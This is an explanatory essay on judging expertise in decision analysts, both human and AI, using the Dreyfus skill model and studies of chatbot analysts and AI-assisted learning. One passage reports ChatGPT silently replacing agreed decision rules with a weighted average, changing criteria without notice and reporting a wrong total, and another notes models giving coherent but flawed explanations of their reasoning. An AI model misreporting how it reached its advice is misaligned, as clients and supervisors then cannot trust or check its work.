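| Marks 3 for everything | 30 | Competent |
| Strongly rejects strict rule-following and treating each request as a separate case, strongly agrees with the other eight | 42 | Proficient |

The third analyst answers just as the model's expert would but falls one point short of the top stage. The first analyst gets a perfect score even though she contradicts herself, claiming both to follow taught rules strictly and to trust her own judgement over them.

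Germanakos and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 54 professionals. Its internal consistency, which measures how strongly answers to different statements correlate, was 0.74 out of a maximum of 1. That is acceptable for a new questionnaire. Removing either of the two statements that the third analyst rejects raises it very slightly, as one would expect if those statements fit poorly with the rest.

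The evidence that the score measures expertise is weaker. The strongest correlation, 0.56, was with a single question on which people named their own stage, so it shows that two kinds of self-report partly agree. Even then the levels did not match, as the 12 people who scored as competent on the questionnaire rated themselves 2.08 out of 5 on average, which is close to advanced beginner. The other 42 scored as proficient or expert, so the study can't show whether the questionnaire can identify people in the first two stages.

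Scores also correlated with a rational decision-making style (0.35) at least as much as with an intuitive one (0.28). The researchers took this as support, because data analysis involves a lot of reasoning. But in the model, intuition distinguishes the higher stages, so scores on a questionnaire that measured those stages should correlate more strongly with an intuitive style.

Germanakos and colleagues measure what they call "perceived expertise," which they say need not match accuracy. That may be good enough for choosing how much help a chart should offer. But a client deciding whose analysis to believe would need to compare the scores with the quality of the analysts' work, which the researchers did not do.

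### Asking a manager

*Dreyfus Five-Stage Model of Adult Skills Acquisition Applied to Engineering Lifelong Learning* (Honken, 2013) offers engineering managers two rubrics, tables that describe what to look for at each stage. A manager uses the first to rate an engineer's knowledge, standard of work, independence, way of making decisions and awareness of the wider context. The second suggests teaching, assignments and feedback to move the engineer up a stage.

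In Honken's example of circuit design, a novice uses Ohm's law to calculate a voltage from a given current and resistance, and the manager says whether the answer is right. An advanced beginner designs a simple circuit and has to realise that Ohm's law applies. An expert takes full responsibility for a circuit board that will go into production. The feedback then comes from whether the board works and stays within budget.

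The best feature of the first rubric is that managers use it to rate one skill at a time. They might call someone an expert at designing supplier audits, but they would not call that person an expert quality engineer. This fits the Dreyfus brothers' view that a person's stage applies to a particular task. However, Honken adapted the rubric from the British conservation standards, so it shares their drawback of making good work part of the definition of an expert.

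Honken reports no test of whether two managers would give the same engineer the same rating. They may well disagree, since instructors who rate resident doctors on similar levels often do. A rating can also confirm itself. If a manager thinks someone is a novice and gives her only textbook exercises, she has no chance to show that she can do more.

### Asking a program

*Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) presents the newest of these instruments, a chatbot method that asks a person a question or two before answering their query. The program uses the replies to estimate the person's stage on that subject, so that it can give a beginner a plain explanation and an expert a dense one. It fills in a form with five headings: what the person knows, what kind of information they rely on, how they decide what matters, whether they reason step by step or respond at once, and how involved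 they are.

Language models clearly judge a person's stage better when they ask questions first. Without questions, they were right 16 to 22 per cent of the time in the main tests, about the same as random guessing among the five stages. Cao and Huang's program, which asked an average of 1.2 rounds of questions, was right in 56 to 77 per cent of its conversations with people, depending on the language model and the set of queries.

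But these people were acting out the stages. Cao and Huang recruited ten graduate students in computer science and AI, and each student played each of the five stages ten times. The students had descriptions of how someone at each stage thinks, sample answers, and a list of the concepts that such a person would know. The program used much the same descriptions to make its estimates. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it recognises someone acting out the model, and a real beginner may not behave like the description.

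The program's estimates also vary from run to run. Cao and Huang measured this by running it several times and calculating Fleiss' kappa, which is (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is how often the runs agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If runs agreed 70 per cent of the time and chance would produce 20 per cent, kappa would be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. In the tests with people, kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.77, so the same person could sometimes get a different stage on another run.

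Such a program is unsuitable for choosing an analyst, and Cao and Huang do not suggest using it that way. A typed answer can show which concepts someone knows, but it is a poor guide to whether the person saw the answer at once or worked it out. Cao and Huang point out that anyone can paste in technical language from the web.

| Instrument | What it rates | Who rates | Evidence of reliability | Evidence of validity |
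|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Expertise Tool | Data analysis in general | The analyst | Internal consistency of 0.74 in 54 people | Mostly correlations with other self-ratings |
| Honken's rubric | One engineering skill | A manager | None reported | None reported |
| Cao and Huang's program | Knowledge of one query's subject | A language model | Kappa of 0.39 to 0.77 with people | 56 to 77 per cent right about acted stages |

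### Skills that a rating can miss

All three instruments treat expertise as something one person has and uses alone, but analysts do much of their work with other people. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) draws on more than 50 years as a decision analyst to describe this part of the job. He uses the management scholar Edgar Schein's distinction between consultants who supply expert information, those who act like doctors by diagnosing the client's problem and prescribing a solution, and process consultants, who help clients solve the problem themselves. Phillips recommends process consulting.

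In the 1980s, a large British organisation asked Phillips to help it decide whether to build a new factory. It had already paid a consultancy, which interviewed key staff, built a model on its own, and recommended a course of action. The client felt the consultants had not dealt with the underlying problem. Phillips brought the same staff together to build a model as a group. The model compared a new factory with refurbishing an old one and with making no change, and the importance of each criterion depended on where the market was heading. They chose refurbishment and soon carried it out.

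Phillips is describing his own success and does not say whether refurbishment paid off, so the case does not prove that his method gives better answers. It does show that a technically capable analyst can fail a client. The staff already had the information they needed, but the first consultants took it away and returned an answer, and nobody helped the group use the information.

Much of Phillips's advice concerns conduct that no questionnaire about data analysis would measure. When drug developers at one meeting began shouting at each other about budgets, he stopped the discussion and asked them to consider how well they were doing at their task. After a silence, someone said, "Not very well." They discussed the reasons for 10 or 15 minutes and then went back to work. He also warns analysts against raising their own ideas too early, in case the client starts to depend on them.

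Phillips's firmest rule is "Never, ever tell the client what to do". This is hard to reconcile with the five-stage model, in which an expert sees the right response at once. An analyst who sees the answer in the first ten minutes may do more good by asking a question and waiting. In Phillips's approach, the analyst is an expert at helping a group to decide, and the client's staff are the experts on factories. A rating of "expert" alone doesn't show which kind of expertise is meant. Little is known about how analysts become expert at helping groups decide. *On becoming an expert in the use of problem structuring methods* (2006), about techniques for helping groups agree on what their problem is, found little formal discussion of how people learn to use them.

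Experienced analysts make mistakes here too, and Phillips describes one of his own. He was helping specialists compare chemicals that make medical scans clearer, and asked them to judge the importance of each criterion for a typical patient. This familiar approach came to mind first, and it had worked for government regulators, who approve drugs for whole populations. It was wrong for the specialists, who objected that they treated individuals and eventually replaced the typical patient with eight different ones.

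Another of Phillips's cases contains an error that a client could have caught, because the decision tree was on paper. A company was choosing between its current product, worth an expected £77.2 million, and a new one worth £81.6 million, or £88.8 million if its introduction went smoothly. The managing director asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million, the gap between £88.8 million and £77.2 million, to ensure a smooth introduction. Phillips said yes. But the new product was already worth £81.6 million without the extra spending, so a smooth introduction would add only £7.2 million. If the company spent £10 million, it would do better than with the old product but worse than if it had launched the new one without the extra spending. The error may have done no harm, because the director thought he could come close to a smooth introduction for less than half of the £11.6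 million.

### A plant expansion, stage by stage

An invented jam company illustrates what an assessor might look for. The company runs out of stock every summer, and its managing director asks an analyst whether to build a second production line for £12 million. The line will bring in £30 million if demand grows and £4 million if it stays flat. The sales director thinks the chance of growth is 0.6, and the finance director thinks it is 0.25.

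If *p* is the chance of growth, the second line has an expected value of 18*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 26*p* − 8, in millions of pounds. It makes money on average if *p* is above about 0.31, so the decision depends on the point the two directors disagree about.

Nobody has told the analyst that the existing line stands idle for a third of the day while staff clean it between flavours. Faster cleaning equipment would cost £2 million and bring in £16 million if demand grows, or £3 million if it doesn't.

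| Option | Demand grows | Demand stays flat | Expected value at *p* = 0.6 | Expected value at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second line | +18 | −8 | 7.6 | −1.5 |
| Faster cleaning | +14 | +1 | 8.8 | 4.25 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faster cleaning, which the managing director's question left out, is the best option on both directors' figures, so they no longer have to agree about demand.

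The next table describes what an analyst at each stage might do, using the stage definitions from 1986 onwards.

| Stage | Framing the problem | Eliciting probabilities | Checking sensitivity | Noticing that the question is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Enters the director's two options, build or don't build, in a standard template | Asks each director for a number and averages them | Raises and lowers every input by 10 per cent, as taught | Answers the question as asked |
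| Advanced beginner | Adds things that caused trouble on earlier projects, such as summer shortages and old machines, without ranking them | Notices that a director sounds too confident and writes it down, but uses the number anyway | Also varies inputs that were important on earlier projects, and reports every result at equal length | Mentions the idle hours in a list of observations |
| Competent | Chooses a goal, such as meeting summer orders cheaply, and drops whatever doesn't bear on it | Decides which probability matters most and plans the interviews around it | Works out which inputs could reverse the advice and calculates the point at which they do | Reviews the goal at a planned point and may find that it leaves out the cleaning |
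| Proficient | Sees in the first meeting that the summer shortages are what matters, then works out how to model them | Senses that the sales director's 0.6 is a target, not a forecast, then considers how to check | Sees that everything depends on demand, then chooses a way to test it | Feels that a second line is an odd answer for a plant that stands idle, then works out what to ask instead |
| Expert | Sees what matters and starts sketching a suitable model in the meeting | Senses the same thing and immediately asks how often past sales targets were met | Goes straight to the one calculation that bears on the directors' dispute | Asks at once what would happen if cleaning took half as long |

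The first three columns describe how an analyst works, whether or not her results are right. She can go straight to a single calculation, choose the wrong one, and still get a high rating for checking sensitivity. The last column does depend on her being right, because she can only notice that a question is wrong if it really is wrong.

Proficient and expert analysts are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference depends on whether the response came at once, and the final report won't show that. It would help to record the meetings and ask the analyst soon afterwards whether she considered any other question before she asked about cleaning, though experts can be wrong about how they reached an answer. Two assessors should rate the same recording separately, so the employer can see how often they agree.

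Speed can also mislead an assessor. An analyst who has just finished a project at another food factory might ask about cleaning in the first five minutes because that was the problem there. Since cleaning is also the problem here, she would look like an expert. To tell whether she is one, the assessor would have to watch her at a plant where cleaning is not the problem.

### Two analysts with the same label

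Suppose an assessor rates two analysts on the jam project, numbering the stages from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). One analyst spent 15 years building financial models for a bank. The other has mostly run planning workshops.

| Task | Former bank analyst | Workshop leader |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | 3 | 4 |
| Eliciting probabilities | 2 | 4 |
| Checking sensitivity | 5 | 1 |
| Noticing that the question is wrong | 2 | 3 |
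| Average | 3 | 3 |

Both analysts are rated competent on average, although each is competent at only one of the four tasks, and those tasks differ. The average isn't meaningful under the model, because the stages are supposed to differ in kind, and there is no way of working halfway between following rules and seeing the answer.

The two analysts would give the company different advice. The former bank analyst would quickly find that the second line pays if the chance of growth is above 0.31. She would mention the idle hours in her notes, but she would report, correctly, that the decision depends on which director is right. The company might then spend months on market research to find out.

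The workshop leader would get better probabilities from the directors and would probably find the cleaning option when he reviewed the goal. But by varying the sales director's 0.6 by 10 per cent either way, he would test only the range from 0.54 to 0.66, in which faster cleaning is always the better choice. He would miss that the second line becomes better when the chance of growth is above about 0.69. If a large supermarket then offered the company a contract, nobody would know that the advice should now favour the second line.

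A company that knew both profiles could hire the workshop leader to find out what the problem is and ask the former bank analyst to check his calculations. If it knew only the label "competent", it would have no reason to do so.

Neither profile covers what happens when the answer reaches the directors. The table of expected values lets the sales and finance directors agree on faster cleaning while still disagreeing about demand, but only if they realize they can. If the analyst just sends them a report recommending cleaning equipment, the sales director may conclude that finance has won, and the company may keep arguing about the second line.

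## Judging AI systems as analysts

The jam company could also put its question to an AI system, which would return a recommendation and a table of expected values within minutes. An assessor could rate the answer with the same rubric as a human analyst's. But a stage label on a machine could mean any of three things:

- The system's work is as good as the work of people at that stage.
- The system reaches its answers in the way the stage describes.
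- The system makes the mistakes that people at that stage make.

A client who hears that a human analyst is a novice expects rule-following, modest results and beginner's mistakes, because we expect these to go together in a person. Stuart Dreyfus relied on this expectation in 1981, when he assigned stages to mathematical models by their contents and then inferred how good their results could be. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do one step of an analysis as well as a professional and get the next step wrong in a way no professional would. Judging them therefore requires separate evidence about how they work, how good their results are and what mistakes they make.

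### How good the work is

Analysts often start by listing a client's objectives, the aims the client will use to compare options. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert took six published papers in which decision analysts had worked out objectives for an organisation or a policy, such as evacuating large buildings. They described each setting to GPT-4o Mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, and asked for a set of objectives twice, once with a short prompt and once with a prompt that explained what makes a good set. They then scored the 12 lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the scores.

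The individual objectives were mostly good, and the lists had median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists as a whole were poor, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Nearly every list had 20 ungrouped objectives, and the lists for evacuating buildings left out the danger to rescuers.

The lists also mixed fundamental objectives, which a client cares about for their own sake, with means objectives, which matter only because they serve something else. In an invented example, the jam company cares equally about profit and jobs in the town, and it scores each of two options out of ten.

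| Objective | Second line | Faster cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 5 | 8 |
| Jobs in the town | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Hours the line runs each day | 3 | 9 |
| Total with running hours | 15 | 19 |

The company cares about running hours only because they bring in profit, so the longer list counts profit twice and reverses the result.

Ralph Keeney, who wrote the evacuation paper and pioneered this way of setting objectives, thought both lists for his problem were better than most individuals could create, but that nobody should use either for a serious analysis. His comment is the study's only comparison with ordinary people, because Simon and Siebert didn't score lists written by beginners, or the published lists, on the same scale. They could say that the system fell short of professionals, but not which stage its work matched.

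The lists for a defence department's energy decisions scored 6 and 5.5 for completeness, far above most of the others. The analysts in that case had drawn their objectives from public documents, which the model may have learned from. A model may therefore sometimes match experts only because their answer was in its training text.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) examined how chatbots handle a whole analysis. They used DEX, a method in which a client arranges criteria in a tree and writes rules to combine them. One rule might be that a high price makes the purchase cost high whatever the registration fee. In June 2025 they asked ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 to help choose an electric car for up to €35,000 in Slovenia. They judged the trees of criteria comparable to the work of the best university students, and thought that getting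 such a list in a minute could save days or even weeks. These were their own judgements, based on one illustrative session with each chatbot and their wider experience of using them.

*Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing what people and language models each contribute to a decision, and includes two benchmark case studies. Judging the contributions is more practical than judging the contributor's stage of skill, because a client can check an option or a probability without knowing how the person or model that supplied it thinks.

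GPT-4o Mini, ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 came out between July 2024 and April 2025, and the strongest systems of December 2026 are several generations ahead of them. Simon and Siebert tried some of their requests on larger systems of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with broadly similar results. INFORMS's press release about the study, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), names four systems, but every published score is for a list by GPT-4o Mini. A company choosing a system today would learn little from these scores about how well that system will perform.

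### Choosing what to find out next

Solving the jam problem also requires deciding what to ask. This skill is hard to score because a client who pursues one question rarely learns where the others would have led. If the jam company builds a second line, it will never find out exactly what faster cleaning would have earned.

When there is no answer to check against, researchers usually measure how often an AI system agrees with people. The AI company Anthropic built a test of this kind, called TASTE, which covers the choice of what to investigate. It uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers had indicated which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60 per cent of the time when it reasoned at greatest length. That is about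 55 of the 92 pairs, and a system that guessed would do at least as well about 4 per cent of the time.

On this test a leading model did much worse than people. But the test measures agreement with researchers, which limits how well any system can score. Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. A system with better judgement than the researchers would lose a point every time it was right and they were wrong. A low score may therefore partly reflect how hard open-ended work is to mark.

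A client cannot tell from these comparisons which stage a system's work belongs to. Simon and Siebert, Bohanec and colleagues, and Anthropic compared systems with decision analysts, students and safety researchers, who were grouped by their jobs or studies and not by Dreyfus stage. To say that a system works at the level of a proficient analyst, a researcher would first need a group of people known to be proficient to compare it with.

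### How the systems reach their answers

In the five-stage model, novices depend on given rules. Simon and Siebert's longer request can serve as a rough test of this, because in it they defined the nine properties and told GPT-4o Mini to leave out means objectives. The rules made little difference. Of 54 scores, 15 rose, ten of them by only half a point, and six fell. The lists still contained many means objectives.

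GPT-4o Mini did worse than a novice who follows rules should have done, but only some of the nine properties are rules that a novice could use. Anyone can check whether an objective begins with "maximise", but judging whether two objectives overlap takes some experience of the subject. The second kind of instruction is more like a maxim, and the five-stage model predicts that maxims do not help people without experience. On that reading, GPT-4o Mini behaved like a novice, even though Keeney thought its lists were better than most people could write.

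Simon and Siebert then tried two more kinds of help on two of the six problems. One was a set of prompts that analysts use to draw objectives out of clients, such as asking for a wish list. The other was an expert's criticism of the first list of objectives, which did not include the correct answer. These are the scores for planning an organisation's cybersecurity.

| Property | Longer request only | With prompts | With criticism | With both |
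|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Decomposable (the client can judge each objective separately) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Each kind of help improved the list a little on its own, and both together improved it a lot, cutting it to six objectives. The score still doesn't measure the system alone, because the criticism came from specialists in the method. Simon and Siebert note that a layperson couldn't easily supply it.

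Breaking a problem into parts also helps language models. *DeLLMa* (2024) presents a procedure that takes a model through a decision under uncertainty in several steps. On problems in agriculture and finance, the procedure raised accuracy by up to 40 per cent compared with existing prompting methods, and it helped most when there were many possible actions.

*LAMDA*, short for "Large Language Model as Decision Analyst", describes a workflow for drawing influence diagrams from ordinary text. An influence diagram is a chart in which shapes stand for decisions, uncertainties and values, and arrows show which affect which. For the jam company, one arrow would run from demand to profit and another from the choice of equipment to profit. If the company commissioned market research, an arrow from the research result to the choice of equipment would mean that the directors would know the result before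 choosing.

In this workflow, a language model proposes the elements of the diagram, and a program checks them and has the model redo any that cause problems. On a new set of decision problems under risk, the workflow led to better decisions than a language model working alone or one prompted to reason step by step. The researchers also applied it to discussions among disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. They still expect people to review the diagrams, which is wise because a program can easily detect some faults, such as arrows that form a loop, but has no similar way of noticing that the diagram leaves out faster cleaning.

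According to *Mind over Machine*, a human expert who starts calculating drops to the competent level at best. These language models made better decisions when they worked through the parts of a problem explicitly, which would suggest a low stage if they were people. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve stages, is that an explicit diagram keeps every option and probability in view, just as written working helps someone doing long division.

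Response speed doesn't settle whether an AI system is working by intuition. In the Dreyfus model, experts respond immediately, but many current systems have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On TASTE, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 48 per cent of pairs at the lowest setting and 60 per cent at the highest. An assessor who treated speed as the sign of intuition would have to rate the system as more intuitive at the setting where it did worse.

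An assessor could ask the system how it reached its answer, but a chatbot's explanation can be wrong, just as experts' accounts of their own thinking can be. Wasserkrug (2026) warns in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models Responsibly in Applied Analytics*, an editorial in an INFORMS journal, that language models can give explanations that seem coherent and authoritative but are badly flawed. So a client currently has no dependable way to tell whether a system works the way a given stage describes.

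### Mistakes that fit no stage

Some of the systems' faults resemble those of people at a particular stage. For example, a list of 20 ungrouped objectives looks like the work of an advanced beginner, who notices many things and gives them equal weight.

The faults that Bohanec and colleagues later found in the car analysis don't fit any stage. ChatGPT had proposed decision rules, and the researchers expected it to use them. When they asked how it had evaluated the cars, it described a different method. It had turned the ratings into numbers, from 4 for excellent to 1 for poor, and taken a weighted average, with weights of 0.4 for cost of ownership, 0.4 for capability and 0.2 for responsibility, which covered safety and sustainability.

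Changing the method can change the advice. Suppose a buyer's rules say that any car with a poor cost rating is poor overall. An expensive car that is excellent in the other two respects should then be rated poor, but its weighted average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8, which rounds to 3, or good. The buyer would have no reason to suspect a problem unless they asked about the method and read the answer closely.

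Bohanec and colleagues found that criteria, scales and rules often changed from one request to the next without notice. The five-stage model describes almost the opposite mistake in competent performers, who keep to a plan when a different one would work better. In another session, ChatGPT multiplied six ratings by their weights and added the results. The products were 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 3.2, but it gave the total as 3.15.

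The correct total is 3.2. An error of 0.05 rarely matters, but a student who could design a tree with 20 branching points would probably have used a calculator.

Newer systems may not make these mistakes, but the mistakes still matter for judging machines because a supervisor uses an analyst's stage to decide where to look for errors. She checks whether a novice's rules suited the case, while with a proficient analyst she might skip the arithmetic and question the plan. If a system's errors don't follow a human pattern, she can infer little from its strengths about where to look, and she has to check everything until she has a record of where it goes wrong.

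### What commitment could mean

From 1986, the Dreyfus brothers also defined the stages by commitment, meaning the performer's involvement in the task. People disagree about whether any AI system has feelings, and a client choosing one can't settle that question. But commitment has several functions in the model, and we can ask whether a system performs each of them.

In Dreyfus's account, people learn from joy and remorse which perspectives to keep. Developers get a similar effect with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system after each success or failure in training, whether or not the system feels anything. A human analyst whose client built the wrong production line will remember it at the next factory, but a chatbot in use usually learns nothing from the results of its advice unless someone records them and uses the record in later training.

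Commitment can also mean keeping to what was agreed, and ChatGPT-o3 did this badly. Bohanec and colleagues suggest using a language model to propose a tree of criteria, then moving it into specialised software called DEXiWin, where the user writes the rules and they stay fixed in a file. A company can get this kind of reliability without the system having any commitment of its own.

A committed analyst also cares what the client wants. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Jagelka, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, working conditions and length of life, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

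A system could achieve this without deep insight into individuals, by knowing only what most people prefer. Suppose 70 per cent of people would choose the first life in a pair. A system that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time, but two randomly chosen people will match each other only 58 per cent of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If a proportion *p* of people would choose the first life, two people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is never greater than the system's rate of agreement, which is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

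Knowing what most people want helps with a first draft, but relying on it for the final one is risky. Bohanec and colleagues warn that the rules a chatbot suggests reflect preferences generalised from many sources, which may differ a lot from the user's own. For example, the majority view will not reflect the wishes of a family firm that would rather stay small than borrow money.

Finally, commitment can mean answering for the advice. An analyst who gives bad advice may lose the client. A system has no job or reputation to lose, although the company that sells it has a reputation at stake. Wasserkrug writes that his journal has received a growing number of papers in which language models give recommendations directly to users, often with no analytics expert involved. He wants authors to validate the output, be open about the risks, and state that the decision-maker is responsible for interpreting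 and acting on it. This is a sensible rule for a journal, but it makes the decision-maker responsible even though they may be the person least able to spot a mistake.

### One scheme for people and machines

*The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) describes expertise in terms meant to apply to both people and machines. It lists 12 skills, including recalling, analysing, evaluating, creating, teaching and changing one's own goals, and 14 stores of knowledge, such as common sense, knowledge of the field, and memories of particular experiences. The scheme does not cover how a person or machine carries out each skill, so it leaves open whether a system thinks like an expert.

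Fulbright applied the list to Deep Blue and to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Both could perceive, analyse, evaluate and act, but only within their games. Neither could teach, and Fulbright doubted that either could truly create. The paper calls this "narrow expertise", and also "weak expertise" because the programs get results without understanding.

For machines, a list of skills has one big advantage over stages because it assumes no fixed order of acquisition. Fulbright's scheme has twelve skills that a performer either has or lacks, and it allows all 2¹², or 4,096, profiles. The 1980 Dreyfus model allowed only five profiles out of 16, on the grounds that human learners acquire its functions in a fixed order. There is no reason to expect a machine to acquire its abilities in the same order as a person. Fulbright's game-playing programs, for example, reached the top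 of their field with only a few of the skills.

The list is less useful for choosing an analyst. It has no levels, so a system either evaluates or doesn't, and "evaluates" would describe both adding up a column correctly and noticing that the client has asked the wrong question. Fulbright's examples are also dated. They are mostly programs limited to their own games, while today's language models can apply general knowledge to almost any subject. The paper also takes its test of expertise from Gobet, who defined an expert as someone whose results are vastly better than most people's, so anyone who uses the scheme still has to measure results.

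### Ten runs on the jam problem

Unlike a person, an AI system can attempt the same problem repeatedly with no memory of its earlier attempts. Suppose an assessor gives a system the jam company's question ten times, each in a new conversation, and rates each answer on the four tasks in the rubric. She combines the top two stages because they differ only in whether the response was immediate. The numbers in this table are invented.

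| Task | Novice (1) | Advanced beginner (2) | Competent (3) | Proficient or expert (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Eliciting probabilities | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Checking sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Noticing that the question is wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.1 |

The system was never competent on two of the four tasks, although its overall average is exactly 3, which would give it the label "competent". In seven runs it asked how the existing line's time is used each day and learned about the cleaning. In the other three it answered the question as asked.

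Those three runs would be expensive. If the chance of growth is 0.6, a company that isn't told about faster cleaning will build the second line, which is worth £1.2 million less than faster cleaning. If the chance is 0.25, it will do nothing and miss an expected gain of £4.25 million. A human analyst labelled competent might well find the cleaning option during a planned review of the goal. If the system had the same label, the managing director would expect it to do that review too, but it never did.

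The one bad run on sensitivity poses a different kind of risk. The second line breaks even when 18*p* = 8(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 0.31. In that run, the system divided 8 by 18 and reported 0.44, which is the break-even odds of growth, not the probability. At 0.425, the average of the two directors' estimates, the line would make £3.05 million on average, but the report would show a loss. Nothing about the other nine runs would warn the company, and the bad report would probably look as professional as the good ones.

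Repetition can reduce the first problem. If the system misses the cleaning in 30 per cent of runs, and the misses are independent, the chance that three runs all miss it is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. But the misses may not be independent. If the system misses the cleaning because the managing director asked only about a second line, every run with that wording could miss it too. The company should therefore vary the question, for example by asking in one run how to avoid running out of stock next summer.

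The company could also test the system on old decisions. If it had records of 40 projects where the original question turned out to be wrong, and the system noticed in 28 of them, the success rate would be 70 per cent, give or take about 14 points. The managing director would learn more from that rate than from any stage label. The test would take an afternoon, whereas testing a human analyst on 40 projects would take years. It would include only the wrong questions that somebody eventually noticed, and the company would have to make sure that the system had not already read how each project ended.

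## Judging analysts who work with AI

Many analysts now use AI tools, so an assessor who reads a finished analysis is often judging a person and a machine together. This renews a concern Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised in 1980, that sophisticated aids might improve performance at one stage but block the move to the next, or even cause regression.

They gave no example or evidence, but the reason follows from their model, in which people learn to recognise situational aspects only by seeing examples. Suppose a program flags every suspicious figure in a company's sales records. A new analyst who relies on it will hand in tables as good as a veteran's from her first week, but may never learn to recognise a suspicious figure herself. If her manager uses a rubric that includes the standard of her work, as Honken's does, he may rate her several stages too high.

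### How much good work still reveals

Ochoa, Huang and Shao (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts in Learning Analytics*, measured how far a tool can hide differences in skill. They used a short data analysis test to sort 39 graduate students into 13 experts, 15 intermediates and 11 novices. These labels reflect test answers, not Dreyfus stages. Each student then worked on three problems about school data, using an early 2024 version of ChatGPT that could write and run code. The easiest problem was to find struggling pupils in a table of marks, and the hardest included drawing a network from a log of online reading.

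Out of 30 points, the experts averaged 24.2, the intermediates 23.2 and the novices 21.4. Seven students, four of them novices, fell from about 9 out of 10 on the easiest problem to about 2 on the hardest. But the 25 students with the best results overall included 10 experts, 11 intermediates and 4 novices. An employer who hired one of those 25 at random would have a 16 per cent chance of getting a novice, compared with 28 per cent for a hire chosen at random from all the students.

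The researchers had no group working without ChatGPT, because the novices could not have done the problems alone. The study therefore can't show how much the tool narrowed the gap, or whether anyone learned from using it. But students who more often checked whether ChatGPT was right, or considered what a result meant for the pupils, scored higher. Using technical vocabulary in their requests made no clear difference. An assessor would thus learn more from watching an analyst use a tool than from reading what she hands in.

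AI tools do not always narrow the gap between more and less skilled people. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems* describes an experiment in which 50 people who were not programmers recreated a web page with an AI tool, and 95 per cent took about as long as professionals. In another, an AI system made the first call to potential credit-card customers and passed the interested ones to sales staff. The best staff were then 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions nobody had trained them for. Crowston and Bolici suspect that the gap is most likely to narrow when the output is easy to judge and needs little editing. If so, an assessor who wants to tell people apart should choose problems where the tool's answer is hard to judge and needs a lot of editing.

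### What people can do without the tool

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the help a tool gives from what its user learns. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans heard a lecture on lung cancer, then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Each then judged whether the growths on 30 scans were malignant. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have an AI system's help in the workshop, while judging the 30 scans, both times or never. The system outlined the growth, gave a probability of cancer and listed measurements. The table shows the percentage of scans the trainees got right.

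| | No AI while judging | AI while judging |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 67.8 | 75.5 |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0 | 81.3 |

Access to the tool added 7.7 points. Trainees who had it only in the workshop gained 3.2 points when they worked alone, though the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about six points.

In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15 they were right 87.7 per cent of the time, against 77.8 per cent for trainees who had never had it. Another group saw only the outline and the probability during the workshop, without the measurements, and later scored 82.4 per cent unaided. The 1980 report warns about aids, but it would still lead us to expect this last result, because the green outline marked examples as a good instructor would.

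He and colleagues think that AI helps people learn when they can still see the case and have to reach their own answer. Their trainees could do both, and had a reason to try because the best 3 per cent won a prize. Tools that supply a complete solution seem to have the opposite effect. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which school students who got full answers to maths problems from a chatbot did worse once they lost access to it.

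Analysts more often use tools of this second sort. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of research on AI and the loss of skills, describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did data-science work that was new to them. Those who used AI did better work than those who didn't, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills and at identifying the AI's limits, and they were more confident in the AI. An employer who judged them only by their work would therefore have preferred the consultants who understood that work less.

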